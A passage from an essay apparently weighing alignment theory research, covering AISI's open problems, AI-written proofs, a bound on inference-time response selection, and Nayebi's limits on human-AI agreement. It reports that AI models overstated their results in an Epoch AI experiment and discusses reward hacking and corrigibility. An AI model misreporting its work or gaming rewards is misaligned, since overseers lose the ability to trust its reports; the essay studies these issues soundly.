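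*Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, argues for theory on the grounds that developers who can't predict what training will produce are building by trial and error and hoping for the best. Advocates of theorems add that proofs would fail for different reasons than experiments. If experimental methods have a 50% chance of being enough, a theory with an independent 6% chance of success raises the total by 3 percentage points. A theory that would work only where experiments work anyway adds nothing.

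Critics object that emphasizing proofs draws people and money away from what matters. Practice has often come before theory. People gambled for millennia before anyone had a theory of probability, and central banks are centuries older than macroeconomics. Among blockchains, Ethereum's developers moved quickly and fixed problems later, while Cardano's developers built on formal methods and have had less success. Researchers may also prove whatever their best technique allows, and only then decide it was the right thing to prove.

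The blockchain example is weaker than it looks, because Ethereum had a head start and hackers have taken hundreds of millions of dollars from its users. A currency can survive such losses, but alignment researchers worry about irreversible failures. The complaint about convenient theorems is more serious and is the main reason to estimate usefulness separately from progress.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, argued in 2021 that the field can't rely on the usual ways of acquiring knowledge. Scientists test predictions and engineers try things and fix what breaks, but nobody can do either with a system that doesn't exist yet. Shimi wanted researchers to use every method they can find and to be explicit about how each one produces knowledge. Theoretical computer science offers several methods, such as showing that a problem is hard by looking for the easiest version that is still hard, because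 the result then covers every harder version. Researchers can now experiment on very capable models, so Shimi's argument applies best to systems well beyond current ones.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith ranks kinds of research by how easily people can evaluate them. The easiest is work that aims to improve a clear number, such as a model's rate of cheating on tests. Ordinary science is harder, but experiments can test its claims. Carlsmith puts mathematics in the same group because people are good at checking proofs. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, is the hardest because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it.

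Carlsmith counts the original papers on debate and logical induction as conceptual research, even though both contain theorems. That makes sense if one separates each proof from the claim that its definitions capture the safety problem. Anyone with enough training can check the proof, but the claim about the definitions matters most for usefulness and was untestable when the papers appeared. The probability that this claim is true is therefore the hardest number for funders to estimate, and expert agreement about it is the least reliable.

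Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build AI systems able to do top-level alignment research without major conceptual advances of this untestable kind. If so, those systems could do much of the remaining theory. But Carlsmith also says that running out of time is a very serious way this plan could fail, and expects that a safe superintelligence will need conceptual work at some point.

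AISI's list of open problems is more specific about what would make a theorem useful. Several of its requests amount to criteria that a funder can apply to any agenda:

- *Can the agent run?* AISI wants guarantees for agents that can run on the hardware of leading AI companies, and not just for idealised ones such as Solomonoff's predictor. One request is for a class of hypotheses in which both planning and regret are computable in polynomial time.
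- *Are the assumptions true of real training?* AISI wants either a good theoretical account of common engineering practices or reasonable assurance that leaving them out is harmless.
- *Does training reach the equilibrium?* AISI asks whether learning theory can detect when a model has got stuck before reaching the strategies that a proof assumes.
- *What happens in the remaining cases?* A guarantee that a system is honest in 99.9% of cases allows 1,000 failures in a million decisions. AISI asks how to keep the error rate that low after deployment and how to limit what a system can do when it does fail.

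The last of these is the easiest to overlook. An error rate of 0.1% is excellent for a chatbot that recommends films, but it could be disastrous for one that controls laboratory equipment, especially if an attacker can choose the inputs.

### AI-written proofs

AI systems have made some kinds of mathematical progress much easier. In October 2026, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

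Inventing a new approach seems to be harder. Epoch AI, a research group, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups. This was a single task, and models are improving quickly, but the result suggests they are better at solving well-stated problems than at finding new methods such as backpropagation.

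AI changes what a funder can learn from an improved theorem. Suppose the test in the staged example was whether anyone would strengthen the theorem within a year. When improvements took months of a specialist's time, 80% of good programs and 20% of bad ones passed. Now suppose AI can supply easy improvements on request, and the pass rates rise to 98% for good programs and 80% for bad ones.

| | Specialists only | With cheap AI proofs |
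|---|---|---|
| Chance that the program is good, before the test | 10% | 10% |
| After a pass | 31% | 12% |
| After a failure | 2.7% | 1.1% |

The funder needs at least a 15% chance of success to justify spending 15 for a payoff of 100, so a pass no longer justifies funding the program. A failure is stronger evidence against the program than before, provided that somebody made a serious attempt. One unsuccessful prompt is weak evidence when a model makes progress on only one problem in eleven, but repeated failures by strong models on a precisely stated next step would be a serious warning.

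Cheap proofs also lower the cost of the program. If the cost in the example fell from 15 to 5, the program would have an expected value of 5 without a test, so it would be worth funding without one. Funders should therefore become more willing to support theory but demand harder tests, such as finding a definition that survives attempts to break it or proving a result for a system that people actually use.

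### The alignment dimension

In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (August 2026), for example, Hanneke, Wang and Xu study a common way to improve a language model without retraining it, which is to generate several responses and pick a good one. They ask when a learner can pick well after seeing a finite number of examples.

In their setup, every response is either good or bad, and for almost every prompt the language model gives a good response with probability at least $\gamma$. The learner gets $m$ random prompts, each with $k$ labelled responses. It must then choose a good response from $k$ unlabelled responses to a new prompt. Apart from the labelled examples, it has only the information that the true labelling rule belongs to some class $R$.

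Their answer resembles the VC dimension. Take $d$ pairs of responses, each pair belonging to some prompt. The class $R$ shatters these pairs if, whichever response we choose from each pair, some rule in $R$ calls all the chosen responses good and all the others bad. The alignment dimension is the largest $d$ for which $R$ shatters some $d$ pairs. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the learner can succeed for every distribution of prompts exactly when this dimension is finite.

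Choosing a good response can be much easier than learning which responses are good. Suppose there are infinitely many prompts, each with two possible responses. The first is always good, and the second may be good or bad, with no pattern across prompts. The VC dimension is infinite, so nobody can learn to label the second response. But the alignment dimension is 0. The learner picks the first response whenever it appears. If it doesn't appear in a large enough sample, the second is almost certainly good, since the model gives good responses often enough that the sample should contain one. A method that first fits a labelling rule to the data can fail because it may label both responses good and pick the bad one.

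The general method learns to compare two responses and then holds a tournament in which every candidate meets every other. Suppose the learner correctly judges every pair with one good and one bad response, and there are $B$ bad candidates. Each good candidate beats all of them and scores at least $B$. A bad candidate can beat only the other bad ones, so it scores at most $B-1$. The winner is therefore good. Hanneke and colleagues show that, for $d \ge 1$, this works with error at most $\varepsilon$ and probability at least $1-\delta$ if

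$$k \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{2}{\varepsilon} \qquad\text{and}\qquad m \ge C\,\frac{k^2}{\varepsilon}\left(d\,\ln^2\frac{dk}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant that they don't specify.

The upper bound on $m$, the number of labelled prompts, is very loose. For example, a rule might classify a response as good if a weighted sum of its 4,096 features reaches a threshold. The class of such rules has alignment dimension 4,096, because shattering $d$ pairs requires the $d$ differences between the paired feature lists to be linearly independent. If the model is right half the time, 8 responses per prompt are enough for an error of 5%, but the bound is then about 940 million prompts, multiplied by $C$. The lower bound is loose in the other direction, because it guarantees failure only if $m$ is at most $d/(4k^2)$, which is 16 prompts here.

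This gap makes further progress very likely. Hanneke and colleagues list finding the best possible sample size as a natural next question, and Hanneke helped close a similar gap in PAC learning. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to improve the bounds and simplify the proofs in their first version, so the published theorem may already include the easiest improvements. A better bound would still be only modest evidence that the agenda is promising, because a gap between two formulas is the kind of problem AI systems can work on with little effort.

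Relaxing the assumptions would be more informative. The theorem assumes that the true rule is in the class, that every response is either good or bad, and that each prompt has several labelled responses, whereas developers usually ask people to compare two. Hanneke and colleagues conjecture that the same dimension might also describe learning from one labelled response per prompt, and they consider learning from real-valued preferences harder. The theorem also gives no limit on computing time.

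Usefulness is the larger problem. Even a perfect version would only select responses that people would label as good, so it would reproduce their systematic mistakes. It would also require new prompts to resemble the training prompts, and an average error rate is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. If a program can check responses automatically, as in much of mathematics and coding, a developer can often run it on the candidates instead of learning how to select them. A fair guess might be an 80% chance of much better bounds within a few years and, if those bounds arrive, a 5% chance that they make real systems noticeably safer, or 4% overall.

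A small experiment could improve that second estimate. Researchers could train a comparison model and a scoring model on the same labels, then check whether a tournament picks better responses than taking the highest score. The theory gives a reason to expect a difference in some cases, but nobody knows whether those cases are common in practice.

### Barriers to agreement

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, took the opposite approach and looked for limits on alignment that no method can avoid. The model has $N$ agents, made up of people and AI systems, and $M$ objectives. For each objective, the agents start with different beliefs about which of $D$ possible states the world is in. They exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates of the objective's expected value are all within $\varepsilon$ of one another.

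The general lower bound is that, for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method needs at least about

$$M N^2 \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits of communication, up to a constant. It holds even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. The expanded paper, Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, adds stronger bounds for restricted kinds of communication. It concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable.

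The general bound is too small to support that conclusion by itself. For one person, one AI system, five objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, it gives about 133 bits, or 17 characters of text. For a million objectives, it gives 3.3 megabytes, about the size of a photograph. Developers already train models on far more text than that. The bound becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is astronomically large, for example if every possible state of the world needs its own objective.

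One of the stronger bounds does grow quickly. If the agents' starting beliefs differ by at least $\nu$, it requires about

$$M N^2\bigl(D\nu + \log_2(1/\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

bits. With 100 yes-or-no facts about the world, $D$ is $2^{100}$. For the same two agents and five objectives, with $\nu = 0.1$, the bound is about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ bits. But it covers only agents that first reconcile their beliefs in a particular way before discussing the objective, and whose messages can shift the odds between states only gradually.

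Nayebi defends the idealised model with the reasoning Shimi described, that if alignment is hard for perfect reasoners with perfect communication, it should be at least as hard for everyone else. That holds for the agents, but the theorems also assume the worst possible objectives and beliefs, while real objectives usually have structure that a learner can exploit, as PAC learners do with conjunctions. The idealised problem therefore has more capable agents than the real one but harder tasks, so a lower bound for it doesn't automatically apply to the real problem.

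Nayebi calculates that two agents with limited computing power could need around $10^{10^{13}}$ basic operations to reach agreement, even with very generous tolerances. This figure comes from an upper bound on one method's running time, so it doesn't prove that agreement is hard. Like Zhang's bound of 70 million, it may mostly reflect the method of proof.

A separate lower bound concerns agents that learn about one another by random sampling. If their beliefs differ only about a very rare state, they need a huge number of samples to discover the difference. The proposition establishes that for any method of this type, there is some case in which sampling misses a rare difference. It doesn't cover methods such as ARC's, which try to find rare failures without sampling. The result is therefore narrower than Nayebi's conclusion that "reward hacking is globally inevitable", meaning that systems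 will always find ways to score well without doing what people want.

A negative result like this would progress if the bound were extended to methods that people actually use, and it would be useful if it changed how those people work. Nayebi draws sensible advice from the theorems: agree on a small set of objectives, exploit the structure of tasks, and concentrate testing where failure would be most harmful. Many safety researchers would accept that advice without a theorem. The bounds would be more useful if a developer could work out from them how small the set has to be, or which situations can safely go untested.

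Nayebi has also proposed a small set of strictly ranked objectives for corrigibility, which means that an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off. Performance on the task ranks last. This is a more direct route to safer systems than a stronger lower bound, and it would be worth funding a test of whether developers can train a current model to respect such a ranking without losing most of its usefulness. A better constant in the general bound would be much weaker evidence for the agenda than success in that test, especially if an AI system found the constant in an afternoon.
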